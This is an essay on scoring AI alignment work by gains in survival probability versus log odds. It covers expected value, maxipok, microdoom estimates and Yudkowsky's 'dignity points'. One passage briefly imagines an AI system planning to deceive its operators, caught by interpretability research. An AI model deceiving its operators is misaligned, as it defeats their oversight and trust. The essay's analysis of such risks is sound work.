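# Measuring the value of alignment work in probability points and in log odds

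## Survival probability, odds and log odds

Alignment work is research and other work to make advanced AI systems pursue the goals that people intend for them. Stuart Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible* gave one influential statement of the problem. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) summarises it as the claim that the central challenge of advanced AI is matching machine objectives to human values, rather than intelligence itself. People who fund or do alignment work have to compare projects. They can score a project by how many percentage points it adds to humanity's chance of surviving the arrival of advanced AI, or by how much it changes the logarithm of the odds of survival, the scale behind Eliezer Yudkowsky's "dignity points". The two scores can imply very different things about a project's worth, especially when the project is aimed at a world where alignment is very hard.

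Survival here means that humanity avoids both extinction and permanent loss of control to misaligned AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes loss of control as AI systems operating outside of anyone's control, with control extremely costly or impossible to regain. Only the impossible cases count as permanent. They need not kill anyone, so a future where people survive but have no say over it counts as failure. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) mentions outcomes that range from dystopia to the complete marginalisation of humanity, locked in indefinitely. The probability of doom is one minus the survival probability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that experts disagree about how likely loss of control is, so a measure of a project's value has to make sense for someone who starts from a survival probability of 1% as well as for someone who starts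 from 99%.

### Odds and bits

If p is the survival probability, the odds of survival are p/(1−p), the chance of survival divided by the chance of failure. Voas and Watt (2024), in *The odds are it's wrong*, use the example of a 25% chance of rain, where the odds of rain are one to three, or about 0.33, and the odds of a dry day are 3. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds recovers the probability, so odds of 3 give 3/4, or 75%. A probability cannot exceed 1, but odds have no upper limit, so 98% becomes odds of 49 and 99.9% becomes odds of 999.

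Log odds are the logarithm of the odds, log(p/(1−p)). They are zero at a probability of 50%, where the odds are 1, negative below it and positive above it. The base of the logarithm only sets the size of the unit. In base 2 the unit is the bit, and gaining one bit doubles the odds. Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, an online tutorial, starts at 50% and doubles the odds five times, raising the probability to 67%, 80%, 89%, 94% and 97%. Each doubling adds one bit, but the first adds 17 percentage points and the fifth adds fewer than three.

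One bit does the following from a wider spread of starting points:

| Survival before | Survival after one more bit | Odds, before and after | Log odds in bits, before and after | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 1:999 to 2:999 | −9.96 to −8.96 | 0.1 |
| 1% | 1.98% | 1:99 to 2:99 | −6.63 to −5.63 | 0.98 |
| 10% | 18.2% | 1:9 to 2:9 | −3.17 to −2.17 | 8.2 |
| 50% | 66.7% | 1:1 to 2:1 | 0 to 1 | 16.7 |
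| 90% | 94.7% | 9:1 to 18:1 | 3.17 to 4.17 | 4.7 |
| 99% | 99.5% | 99:1 to 198:1 | 6.63 to 7.63 | 0.5 |

In general, one bit raises p to 2p/(1+p), a gain of p(1−p)/(1+p). The gain is largest from a starting probability of 41.4%, which one bit raises to 58.6%, a gain of 17.2 points. The rows for 10% and 90% differ, even though both starting points are equally far from 50%, because a bit moves 10% towards the middle and 90% away from it.

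### The logistic function and its slope

Natural logarithms, in base e, make the calculus simpler. Let x = ln(p/(1−p)). Solving for p gives the logistic function:

p = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Its graph is an S. It rises almost exponentially while p is near 0, runs nearly straight through the middle, and flattens out as p approaches 1. Adding a given amount of log odds means moving a given distance to the right along the horizontal axis, and how far one climbs in doing so depends on where one stood. (Whether a piece of alignment work really does add the same log odds wherever one stands is a separate, empirical matter.)

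The slope follows in two steps. Write x as ln p − ln(1−p) and differentiate with respect to p:

dx/dp = 1/p + 1/(1−p) = 1/(p(1−p))

If p is the probability of survival and x is its natural log odds, then dp/dx = p(1−p). A small gain in log odds therefore raises the probability by about p(1−p) times that gain. This multiplier is 0.25 at 50%, 0.09 at 10%, 0.0099 at 1% and just under 0.001 at 0.1%. A project that adds 0.01 to the log odds raises the probability by about 0.25 percentage points for someone who puts survival at 50%, and by about 0.001 percentage points for someone who puts it at 0.1%, a ratio of about 250.

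The rule is accurate only for small gains. A gain of one bit is about 0.69 in natural units. Starting from 50%, the rule gives 17.3 points for that gain, close to the true figure of 16.7. Starting from 0.1%, it gives 0.07 points instead of the true 0.1, because the curve gets steeper as the probability rises from there.

Statisticians often encounter this difference between probability and log odds. Allison (2017), in *In Defense of Logit*, looked at diabetes among 10,335 people in an American health survey. A logistic model gave no evidence that the odds ratio between Black and other respondents changed with age. A linear model of the probabilities, fitted to the same people, estimated a gap of 0.4 percentage points at age 20 and 7.4 at age 74. Allison explains that diabetes is rare among the young, where the logistic curve is shallow, so the same odds ratio makes only a small difference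 in probability. *Success Rates or Log-Odds?* (Linacre, Mosteller and Tukey, 1993) discusses a comparison of two treatments given to easy-to-treat and hard-to-treat patients. A straight line through the success rates eventually rises above 100% for easy patients and falls to zero for hard ones, neither of which makes sense. Straight lines in log odds become S-curves when converted back to percentages, and they stay between 0% and 100%.

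### Four ways to state one gain

Suppose a project raises the survival probability from 20% to 40%. We can measure its effect in four ways. In the formulas, p₀ is the probability before the project and p₁ is the probability after it.

| Quantity | Formula | From 20% to 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in points | p₁ − p₀ | 20 points |
| Relative rise in survival | p₁/p₀ − 1 | 100% |
| Relative cut in doom | 1 − (1−p₁)/(1−p₀) | 25% |
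| Gain in log odds | log₂ of the new odds divided by the old odds | 1.42 bits |

A project that raises the probability of survival from 20% to 40% doubles our chances and also cuts the probability of doom by a quarter, from 80% to 60%. The log-odds gain combines these two relative measures. The odds are the probability of survival divided by the probability of doom, so doubling the first and shrinking the second by a factor of 4/3 multiplies the odds by 2 × 4/3. In bits, the rise in survival contributes 1 and the fall in doom contributes 0.42.

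In 1958 the Canadian physician and biostatistician Mindel Sheps described a version of this problem in medicine. She pointed out that one can credit a treatment with the absolute increase in survivors, the percentage increase in the living or the percentage decrease in the dead, and that the three often differ greatly in size. Huitfeldt (2022), in *Mindel C. Sheps*, recounts that she recommended the percentage decrease in the dead for treatments that help, because they act on people who would otherwise have died. If a polio vaccine never causes polio, the relative cut in polio is exactly the share of would-be cases that the vaccine prevents. If an alignment project likewise never turns a success into a failure, the relative cut in doom is the share of otherwise doomed futures that the project rescues, which is one in four in the example.

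Huitfeldt, Fox and colleagues (2021), in *Shall we count the living or the dead?*, compare the odds ratio with these measures and choose among them by how stable they are across groups. A doctor usually predicts a patient's risk with treatment by combining the patient's risk without treatment with a published effect size. The prediction is right only if the effect, on whichever scale the doctor uses, is the same for this patient as for the people in the trial. Stability is therefore a reason to prefer one scale when applying a result from one group to another, but it doesn't establish that equal steps on that scale are equally good for the patient.

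Choosing between probability points and log odds can reverse a ranking. Shannin and Brumback (2022), in *Death or survival, which you measure may affect conclusions*, compared death rates among people with COVID-19 in Mexico and Italy in June 2020, setting confounding aside for illustration. Among people aged 40 to 49, the rate was 7.5% in Mexico and 0.9% in Italy. Among those aged 60 to 69, it was 25.3% and 10.6%. If Italy's healthcare system accounted for these differences, having it in Mexico would raise the survival probability of the older group more (14.7 percentage points against 6.6), but would raise the log odds of survival of the younger group more (about 2.2 against 1.0, using natural logs).

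| Gain from Mexico's death rate to Italy's | Aged 40–49 | Aged 60–69 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in points | 6.6 | 14.7 |
| Relative rise in survival | 7.1% | 19.7% |
| Relative cut in deaths | 88% | 58% |
| Gain in log odds | 3.2 bits | 1.5 bits |

The difference in survival is larger for the older group when measured in points or as a relative rise in survival, but larger for the younger group when measured as a relative cut in deaths or in log odds. Assuming the healthcare system caused the difference, moving about 7 older patients to the Italian system would save one life, compared with about 15 younger patients.

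Shannin and Brumback also proved that when the two relative measures agree on which group gains more, points and the odds ratio agree with them. If two projects start from the same survival probability, the one that ends higher gains more on all four measures. The measures can disagree only when the starting probabilities differ, as when one compares a gain in a world where alignment is easy with a gain in a world where it is hard, or an optimist's view of a project with a pessimist's view of the same project.

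A change measured in probability points or log odds has the same size whether we count survival or doom; only its sign flips. The two relative measures lack this property, so the same project can look impressive or trivial depending on which outcome we count. For example, raising the probability of survival from 1% to 2% doubles it, but cuts the probability of doom by only about 1%, from 99% to 98%.

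### Near zero and near certainty

When survival is unlikely, 1−p is close to 1, so the odds are close to p and the log odds are close to log p. Voas and Watt say this resemblance holds up to a probability of about 0.1. An increase from 10% to 15% raises the probability by half and the odds by 59%, which are still fairly similar, but an increase from 60% to 75% doubles the odds while raising the probability by only a quarter. Gaining one bit therefore roughly doubles the chance of survival for a pessimist and roughly halves the chance of doom for an optimist who puts survival at 99%.

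A gain in log odds is different from a relative rise in survival, though. George, Stead and Ganti (2020), in *What's the Risk*, criticise the risk ratio because it is 2 both for a rise in risk from 0.1% to 0.2% and for a rise from 45% to 90%, even though the second adds 45 percentage points and the first 0.1. Log odds rise by one bit in the first case and about three and a half in the second.

Log odds run from minus infinity at a probability of 0 to plus infinity at a probability of 1. Even well short of these ends, gaps of equal size in percentage points can differ greatly in log odds. Arbital compares the gap between one in a million and 1% with the gap between 10% and 11%. Both are about one percentage point wide, but the first is 13.3 bits and the second is 0.15 bits. A project that raised the probability of survival from 99% to 100% would also add one percentage point, but its gain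 in log odds would be infinite. So would the gain from any project that raised the probability from exactly 0 to any positive value, however small.

In *0 And 1 Are Not Probabilities*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky takes these infinities as a reason to doubt that 0 and 1 are probabilities, since no finite amount of evidence could bring anyone to either. He favors log odds because the distance between two degrees of confidence then equals the amount of evidence needed to go from one to the other. It takes one bit of evidence to move a person from 0.1% to 0.2%, and one bit to move a person from 50% to 67%, though the second change is about 167 times as large in percentage points. But this is a claim about belief, and the mathematics doesn't determine whether bringing about the first change is as good as bringing about the second.

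## Probability points and expected value

The case for scoring alignment work in probability points is an expected-value argument. Suppose that the worth of an act is its expected value, which is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability and added up. Suppose also that only two outcomes matter, survival and failure, and that survival is better by a fixed amount V. Finally, suppose that the act changes the chance of survival and nothing else. If we set the value of failure at zero, the future is worth pV before the act and (p + Δp)V after it, so the act itself is worth:

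(p + Δp)V − pV = Δp · V

The starting probability cancels out when calculating the gain in expected value. Raising the probability of survival from 1% to 2% is therefore worth exactly as much as raising it from 50% to 51%, even though the first gain is about one bit in log odds and the second is about 0.06 bits.

Risk aversion alone doesn't change this result. A risk-averse person might value the second billion happy lives less than the first, but with only two possible outcomes, their difference in value is still a single number, V. Anyone who thinks a point near zero should count for more or less than a point in the middle has to reject one of the premises.

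Points can also be averaged across possible worlds, weighted by credence. If someone has 20% credence in a world where a project raises the probability of survival by 5 points, that world contributes one point to the project's overall gain. Log odds don't average this way, so the two measures can rank work for easy, intermediate and hard worlds differently.

### Maxipok

Nick Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, proposed a rule of thumb based on similar reasoning. The rule, which he called maxipok, is to maximise the probability of an okay outcome, meaning any outcome that avoids existential disaster. He argued that such a disaster would be so bad that reducing its probability should be a dominant consideration for anyone acting out of concern for humanity as a whole. He contrasted maxipok with maximin, the rule of choosing the act with the best worst case. Since we can never rule out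 extinction, the worst case always includes it, and following maximin would mean choosing whatever is most enjoyable if extinction is near.

Maxipok is no reason to prefer points to log odds. One person choosing among several acts starts from a single survival probability, so the same act scores highest on both measures. The size of a gain in points matters when that person must decide how much to pay for it, or when a project would help in one possible world and not in another.

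The research organisation Forethought has criticised maxipok because acts can change more than the probability of survival. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) splits the value of an act into two parts. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if we avoid it, with subscript b for doing nothing special and x for doing the act:

ΔEV = (P_x − P_b)K_b + P_x(K_x − K_b)

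The first term is Δp · V. The second is the change in how good a surviving future would be, which a score in points leaves out. In the essay's example, a strong world government would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism from 1% to zero, but also lock in authoritarian control and make all future civilisation 5% less valuable. If a surviving future without the government is worth 1, the first term is +0.01 and the second is −0.05. The government is still the better choice under Maxipok. The case for it is even stronger in log odds, because raising the chance of survival from 99% to 100% is an infinite gain.

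Maxipok would be safe to follow if every likely future were either close to worthless or close to the best possible, whatever we did. Forethought calls this claim Dichotomy and rejects it, partly because groups with different values may divide up the resources of space, which could leave the total value anywhere in between. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the essay, one reader replied that a rule of thumb can't be false, and that we should judge it by how often it gives good answers compared with other rules. Another commenter defended a weaker dichotomy, in which most things that could lock in a worse future would destroy over 90% of the future's value, and so would count as existential catastrophes themselves.

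Technical alignment research seems less likely than a world government to have a large side effect on the quality of the future, so Δp · V is probably a better approximation of its value. But V could still differ between possible worlds.

### When a surviving future is worth less

Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) models the expected value of the future as S × F. S, for surviving, is the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, from AI or any other cause. F, for flourishing, is the expected value of the future if we avoid that loss, as a fraction of the value of a best feasible future. One point of S is therefore worth 0.01 × F, and one point of F is worth 0.01 × S.

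| S | F | Worth of one point of S | Worth of one point of F | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.0065 | 1.3 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.0005 | 0.0095 | 19 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 99 |

A low F makes survival work look worse compared with work on improving the future. It doesn't change how survival projects rank against each other, as long as F is the same wherever they succeed, because it reduces all their values by the same factor.

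F may well differ, though. In an example from Forethought, the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. In the well-run world, F is 19% and the risk of catastrophe is 2%. In the badly run world, F is 1% and the risk is 38%. The expected value of F is initially 10%. Suppose we then learn that a catastrophe would have happened without our work. The probability that we are in the badly run world is now 0.38/(0.38 + 0.02), or 95%, and the expected value of F falls to 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 19%, or 1.9%. A point of survival is therefore worth about a fifth of what it first seemed, because catastrophes happen mostly in badly run worlds.

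This matters for work aimed at hard worlds, but the effect depends on why they are hard. If alignment is hard because companies and governments are reckless, the same recklessness could spoil the future even if alignment narrowly succeeds. If alignment is hard for purely technical reasons, there is less reason to expect a poor future. Harder worlds could even have better futures if they survive. Forethought notes that if very efficient AI algorithms are possible, AI might become dangerous faster, but a surviving civilisation could also produce more value per unit of computation. It finds the first argument stronger, but acknowledges that this is debatable.

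Someone who thinks V varies can multiply each possible world's V by the points gained there and average the results, weighted by credence. The value of a point can then differ between worlds, but within a world every point is still worth the same.

### Microdooms

Some people measure Δp in microdooms. A microdoom is a one-in-a-million probability of existential catastrophe, so a percentage point contains 10,000 of them. An early model of AI safety careers used this unit when the field had about 350 people. Its author supposed that growing the field from nothing to an ideal size of 100,000 would cut existential risk by 20 percentage points, with logarithmic returns. This formula reproduces the result, where R(n) is the reduction from n people:

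R(n) = 20 points × ln n / ln 100,000

On this curve, the first 350 people account for about 10 of the 20 points, and one more person averts 49 microdooms, or 0.0049 points. The slope is inversely proportional to the number of people in the field, so with 1,100 people and the other inputs unchanged, one more person would avert about 16 microdooms.

The same author also tried a Pareto distribution, where 10% of people account for 90% of the impact. If 350 people together cut the risk by 10 points, they avert an average of 286 microdooms each. But the median person averts only 31, and someone at the 90th percentile averts 269, which is still below the average. These figures divide up the field's total impact, so they don't measure what one more person would add. A third calculation assumed that growth from 350 to 10,000 people would cut the risk by another 10 points, which is about 10 microdooms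 per added person when divided evenly. None of these totals came from measuring how much alignment work had reduced the risk.

The author also set the total reduction as a fixed number of percentage points. A cut from 70% to 50% counts the same as a cut from 20% to zero, so a pessimist and an optimist who use the same inputs get the same number of microdooms.

In a more recent estimate, *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?*, Hazem (2026) assumed that every doubling of cumulative safety research reduces the risk of AI catastrophe by 5% of its current level, and estimated that the field had about 1,100 researchers. A student graduating in 2029 would add about 1.7 quality-adjusted years of research to a total of roughly 15,000. Hazem counted only 30% of the student's contribution, because someone equally good might have taken the job instead. With a 0.75% risk of catastrophe,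 these inputs imply about 0.02 microdooms for a whole career.

Hazem had attributed the 0.75% to the forecasting group Samotsvety, but a member pointed out that its 2022 estimate was 25%. Changing only that input multiplies the answer by 33, to about 0.6 microdooms. Hazem has since warned that other numbers may be wrong too, and endorses the calculation only as a demonstration of what AI-sceptical assumptions imply. The 5% is also a guess, since nobody has measured it, and Hazem calls it the parameter they are least confident about.

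If work cuts the risk by a fixed fraction, it is worth more points the higher the estimated risk. A 5% relative cut is worth 0.05 points if the risk is 1% and 4.5 points if it is 90%. If work instead adds a fixed amount to the log odds of success, it is worth very few points when failure is almost certain. Scoring in points therefore makes work on hard worlds look worthless only when combined with an assumption about how much the work can change the probability there.

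Δp can also be negative. Yudkowsky commented on Hazem's post that the whole difficulty is making one's impact positive, since even useless work does harm by drawing attention away from better work. Another commenter, Michael Dickens, thought that much past safety research had done harm by making AI easier to commercialise. Neither Hazem's model nor the earlier one includes this possibility.

Dividing a project's cost by the probability points it gains allows comparison with other projects. *Introducing Impact List* (2026) presents a website that ranks philanthropists by the estimated impact of their donations. For existential risks, the site uses the "cost per microprobability", the cost of changing an event's probability by one in a million. Its figure for AI safety was about $1.2 million per microprobability, or $137 per life saved over the next hundred years. The charity evaluator GiveWell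 estimates that its top charities save a life for about $3,000 to $5,500. Impact List's creator relied heavily on language models for the site's estimates and describes those estimates as very approximate.

### What "worthless" can mean

A project can add very little in points and still be a good use of money. For a pessimist who puts survival at 0.1%, a project that adds 0.01 to the natural log odds of survival adds only about 0.001 points, or 10 microdooms. With 8 billion people alive, that is 80,000 lives saved in expectation. Saving as many through GiveWell's charities, at $5,000 per life, would cost $400 million.

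A pessimist who expects the project to gain 0.001 points needs to know whether another alignment project would gain more, or whether the same money and effort would do more good outside alignment. The much larger gain an optimist expects from the same project is the wrong comparison, because the pessimist doesn't believe it is achievable.

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, makes this kind of comparison with consumption as the alternative. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person. In Jones's baseline, there is a one-time extinction risk of 1% in ten years. Spending can eliminate at most half of that risk, and spending one year's GDP would eliminate half of that half. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year, even if future generations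 count for nothing. Across 10 million simulations with different inputs, the best policy averages 8.1% of GDP.

In a third of those simulations, the best amount to spend is zero. Roughly, this happens when

ξ · T · WTP < 1

where ξ is the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, T is the number of years available, and WTP is the value of the lives at stake from the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. The baseline gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If spending were a fifth as effective, the result would be 0.6 and Jones would recommend spending nothing. The lives would still matter as much as before, but even the first dollar would do less good as safety spending than as consumption.

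Counting future people makes V much larger but less certain. Hazem assumed 3.3 billion births per generation, a 2% chance per generation of extinction from causes other than AI (the background risk), and a 50% chance that an AI catastrophe would be permanent. These assumptions put about 90 billion people at stake. If the background risk were 0.2%, the figure would be over 800 billion. The philosopher David Thorstad, interviewed in *Evidence, Uncertainty, and Existential Risk*, counts ignoring background risk among the mistakes in this kind of reasoning. Someone who expects many later dangers should put a lower value on surviving AI.

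If V has no upper limit, any positive Δp can outweigh any certain benefit B, since V only has to exceed B/Δp. Philosophers call this problem fanaticism. It has little bearing on a project worth 10 microdooms, because the lives of people alive today can justify the work. It matters far more for someone who puts the probability of survival at 2^−75, a figure from the dispute over how pessimistic one can reasonably be. Doubling that probability would save about 2 × 10^−13 present lives in expectation, so the work could only be worthwhile if V were astronomically large.

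One response is to put an upper limit on how good a future can be. For any given sacrifice, some Δp is then too small to justify it. Forethought objects that a limit on total value makes the value of our actions depend on how good things are elsewhere, including in ancient societies or alien civilisations. It also argues that there is no matching limit on how bad a future can be, because a future full of suffering seems to keep getting worse as it gets bigger. If only the value of good futures is limited, even a very small chance of a vast, terrible future could make V negative, and raising the probability of survival would then do harm.

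## Log odds in Yudkowsky's writing: dignity points

In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a dialogue for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit he co-founded. One of its characters uses log odds to explain why a project isn't worth saving. In a post on 1 April 2022 announcing a "death with dignity" strategy for MIRI, he used the same scale to encourage people to keep working on alignment, even though he thought humanity would almost certainly fail to solve it.

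### The drone company

The dialogue is between Coral, a computer security expert, and Amber, who has invested in a company that wants to build drones to buy and sell goods in countries with poor markets. The company's head, Mr. Topaz, plans to think about security after he has a working prototype, and he dismisses the worry that someone might trick the drones into handing over money. Coral thinks a system this new can be secure only if one of its founders has a rare talent for noticing the hidden assumptions in a safety plan. She thinks Topaz lacks this talent and wouldn't listen to anyone who had it.

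Amber asks Coral to give him some advice anyway. She says that even raising the chance of a secure product from 0% to 10% would be very valuable to the people who need the drones. Coral answers that effort multiplies the odds rather than adding percentage points. She puts the odds against success at 1,000,000 to 1. A few polite tips might make success five times as likely and bring the odds to 200,000 to 1, but the probability would still round to 0.0%. If the project had started with a 15% chance, she says, it could make sense to look for ways to reach 30% or 80%.

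| Change | Gain in bits | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Advice to Topaz, from 1,000,000:1 against to 200,000:1 against | 2.32 | 0.0004 |
| A sound project, from 15% to 30% | 1.28 | 15 |
| A sound project, from 15% to 80% | 4.50 | 65 |
| Amber's hope for Topaz, from 1,000,000:1 against to 10% | 16.76 | 10 |

Advising Topaz gains nearly twice as many bits as raising the sound project from 15% to 30%, but the sound project gains 37,500 times as many probability points. To reach the 10% Amber hopes for, Coral would have to quintuple Topaz's odds more than seven times in a row.

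Coral uses log odds to predict what effort will achieve, then decides whether the effort is worthwhile by looking at the resulting change in probability points. She says people eventually have to triage their efforts and "give up on what can't be salvaged". Someone who wanted as many bits as possible would instead choose Topaz over a project that could go from 15% to 30%. Coral's prediction is loose, since she says only that success "often" follows a logistic curve, and Yudkowsky made up the drone figures to illustrate the point.

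Coral goes to see Topaz in the end, joking that a character in a dialogue has low opportunity costs. The joke fits her argument, because triage only makes sense when there is something better to do. If Coral has nothing else to do that afternoon, she may as well try for a gain of even 0.0004 points.

### Dignity as log odds

By 2022 Yudkowsky thought that humanity was in roughly Topaz's position. In December 2020 Nate Soares, who then led MIRI, had written that the research push it began in 2017 had "largely failed". Yudkowsky didn't expect anyone else's research to succeed either. He recognised that it is hard to stay motivated when doubling the chance of survival only takes it from "0% to 0%". He therefore suggested that people try to help humanity die with slightly more dignity, which he measured by humanity's log odds of survival. A project that doubles a very small chance of survival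 adds one bit of dignity.

The 0% has to be a rounded figure, because doubling a probability of exactly zero gains nothing. Readers disagreed about what number Yudkowsky had in mind. One defender of the post took it to mean a chance too low to estimate well, and low enough that a lot of progress would still leave it below 10%. Another reader asked whether it could be as low as one in a billion and was told that this would be shocking, while one in 100,000 would be very pessimistic. Yudkowsky later gave a less extreme figure. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, reports that he told a *New York Times* columnist he had a 99.5% chance of dying at the hands of AI. If that was also his probability of doom, he put the chance of survival at 0.5%.

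One bit is worth very different amounts from these starting points:

| Survival before | Gain in points from one bit | Expected lives saved, of 8 billion | Bits needed to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.5 | 40 million | 7.6 |
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 8 million | 10.0 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.001 | 80,000 | 16.6 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.0000001 | 8 | 29.9 |

If humanity's chance of survival is 0.1%, a project that added one bit would be one of the best things anyone could do, even counting only people alive today. If the chance is one in a billion, the same bit would save eight lives in expectation, which charities recommended by GiveWell could do for about $40,000. A pessimist who rounds both chances to zero can't tell whether the work is worthwhile, and scoring in bits doesn't help, because both projects score one.

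Yudkowsky agreed that humanity would survive if it gained enough bits. Ten bits would raise the probability of survival from 0.1% to slightly over 50%. But he expected a handful of projects to add a few bits in total, and bad news to make the situation look worse in the meantime. Without bad news, five bits would raise the probability from 0.1% to 3.1%.

Yudkowsky's examples of dignity are less mathematical than his definition. In one, Chris Olah's research into what happens inside neural networks lets someone warn an AI company that its system might be planning to deceive its operators, but the managers go ahead anyway. Yudkowsky thinks humanity dies with more dignity in that case than if nobody could have given a warning. This fits the everyday sense of dignity, as credit for having tried, but under the log-odds definition the warning earns credit only if the ability to give it made survival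 more likely beforehand.

Yudkowsky connects dignified behavior to the odds of survival by supposing that his pessimism might be wrong in some way that makes alignment easier. Humanity's ability to take advantage of this would then depend on how seriously people had already been working on the problem. That is a good reason to expect dignified behavior to raise the odds, but a heroic effort on a method that could never have worked looks dignified and adds no bits. Yudkowsky also says that anyone who helps humanity gain one dignity point dies with a hundred points of their own. This exchange rate doesn't follow from the definition and seems to be meant as encouragement.

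### Whether the two texts conflict

Coral dismisses a project that could gain 2.32 bits, while Yudkowsky asks his readers to take pride in gaining one bit. The main difference is that people could look for an alternative to Topaz, whereas humanity has no other Earth to work on. Coral tells Amber that if those countries need secure drones, somebody other than Topaz will have to build them, though she doubts that Amber's friends in venture capital could recognise the right person.

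Topaz's company and the sound company start from different probabilities of success, so one can gain more bits while the other gains more points. But alignment projects all contribute to the same outcome, so a person with a single estimate of survival will rank them in the same order in either unit. Using Yudkowsky's unit therefore can't lead a pessimist to favor a project that would do less for survival.

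But people also have to decide how hard to work, and here Yudkowsky reasons much as Coral does. He writes that he fought hardest when survival seemed to be around 50%, borrowing against his future and burning himself out to some degree. By 2022 he was trying a little less hard. He explains that some times matter more than others because the success curve is steeper then. One bit raises the probability of survival by 16.7 percentage points at 50% and by 0.1 points at 0.1%. If he had cared equally about every bit, a fall from 50% to 0.1% would have given him no reason to ease off.

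Another possible reason for Yudkowsky to work less is that his work had come to add fewer bits per year, which would matter even to someone who valued all bits equally. Rob Bensinger, a colleague at MIRI, said at the time that Yudkowsky and Soares had become less sure which actions would help most. The reason Yudkowsky gives in the post, though, is the slope of the curve, which matters only to someone who cares about probability points.

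The texts are compatible if bits measure progress and probability points measure its value. They would conflict only if Yudkowsky meant that a bit is equally valuable whatever the starting probability.

### A goal, a unit or a change of attitude

Some of the post's wording does suggest that people should ultimately care about log odds. Jeffrey Ladish (2022), in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, summarises the post as claiming, among other things, that the right thing to do is to maximise the log odds of humanity's survival. This claim is weaker than it sounds, since someone maximising the probability of survival would choose the same projects. Someone who treated log odds as a literal goal would also have to be willing to give up as much for a bit at 0.1% as for a bit at 50%, and Yudkowsky wasn't.

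Dignity points could instead be simply a unit of measurement, useful because it keeps small probabilities from all looking like zero. Bits also suit pessimists, who often have a better idea of how much a project would multiply the chance of survival than of what that chance is. Suppose Coral is wrong about Topaz and the odds against him are 10,000,000 to 1. Making success five times as likely is still worth 2.32 bits, but the gain in percentage points falls from 0.0004 to 0.00004. Someone who can't decide whether the chance of survival is 0.1% or 0.001% can still say that one project would multiply it by 1.1 and another by 1.2.

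A commenter on Ladish's post went further, arguing that people can sense differences in dignity more finely than changes in the risk of death. They may give two plans the same 0% chance of survival and still notice that one is worth three units of dignity and the other four. The commenter called this claim the crux and thought the framing wouldn't make sense to anyone who rejected it. The argument depends on people's sense of dignity being a good guide to the odds of survival. Nobody in the discussion offered evidence that it is, and it would mislead someone with a weakness for heroic but useless efforts.

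Bensinger gave the fullest account of what Yudkowsky meant, in a comment that he said Yudkowsky and Soares had read and endorsed. He described dignity as a mindset that Yudkowsky had found motivating, in which people keep improving the probability of success without becoming attached to the idea that it will end up high. Yudkowsky recommended it to others who shared his pessimism, as protection against self-deception. In much of the post, he warns against one form of self-deception, assuming something convenient because everyone is doomed otherwise. A defender of the post described maximising dignity as simply a reframing of maximising the probability that humanity survives and flourishes.

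This account fits the post best. On this account, the aim is survival, progress is measured in bits, and the talk of dignity is meant to help people keep going when the probability barely moves. It also explains how Yudkowsky could recommend counting bits and still work less hard when each bit was worth fewer probability points.

The post's April Fool's Day date confused readers. Near the end, an imaginary reader asks whether it is all an April Fool's joke. Yudkowsky answers that of course it is, adds that it may be a preview of what he will need to say later, and tells the reader to decide by working out what is true. Bensinger said that this answer was a joke, and that the title was too because a way of staying motivated is not really an organisational strategy, but that the rest was sincere. One reader replied that the confusion was understandable, since the post joked about which parts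 were jokes.

Yudkowsky had been saying similar things for months. In a discussion MIRI published in November 2021, he said the way to prepare for unexpected good luck was probably to try to die with more dignity. Ladish had also heard him make most of the post's claims on other days of the year.

Bensinger denied that MIRI had given up on reducing the risk, or that it required its staff to share Yudkowsky's outlook. Five MIRI researchers had answered Bensinger's survey a year earlier, and they put the risk of existential catastrophe from AI at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%. He cautioned that so few answers might not be representative. One more bit would raise the chance of survival by 16.7 percentage points on the most optimistic of these estimates and by 1.9 on the most pessimistic. Those two researchers could therefore agree on how many dignity points a project earned but differ by a factor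 of nearly nine on how much it improved the chance of survival.

### The dispute over motivation

Dignity may be meant to keep people working, but Ladish thought that for many people it would do the opposite. He accepted the aim of raising the log odds and considered his own strategy identical to Yudkowsky's, but he found the phrase "dying with dignity" depressing. When he searched for it online, the first results were about terminally ill patients choosing to end their lives, which suggests accepting death rather than fighting it. He preferred to think of a card player who is losing badly and plays for the few draws that could still win the game. He also wanted to keep hoping for a good future, whereas Yudkowsky had told readers not to get their hopes up.

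Several people who commented on Yudkowsky's post felt the same way. In one of the most prominent replies, a reader rejected the idea whatever the odds, because helping humanity die with dignity felt like giving up, and didn't expect to fight nearly as hard for dignity as for a wonderful future. Another reader couldn't understand why the post was so popular, and doubted that it would make anyone happier or more productive. Ladish reported that a leading alignment researcher had told him that Yudkowsky's constant talk of plans failing had hurt their motivation, though Ladish didn't know how common this was.

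Others said the post had spurred them to act. One reader said that the post, together with a technical report whose strategy they thought unworkable, had convinced them that nobody knew what to do and that they should try to solve alignment themselves. They set aside four days to see whether they could make progress. Another replied that a similar experience had led them to reorganise their life, and a third had decided that they couldn't leave the problem to the experts.

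These comments can't show whether the post did more good or harm. People who comment tend to have strong reactions, and most of these commenters were describing intentions they had formed within days of reading the post. The researcher Ladish mentioned was reacting to what Yudkowsky had been saying for a long time, so the new framing may have had little to do with that reaction. One of Yudkowsky's co-workers thought different attitudes suit different people and didn't recommend this one to everybody.

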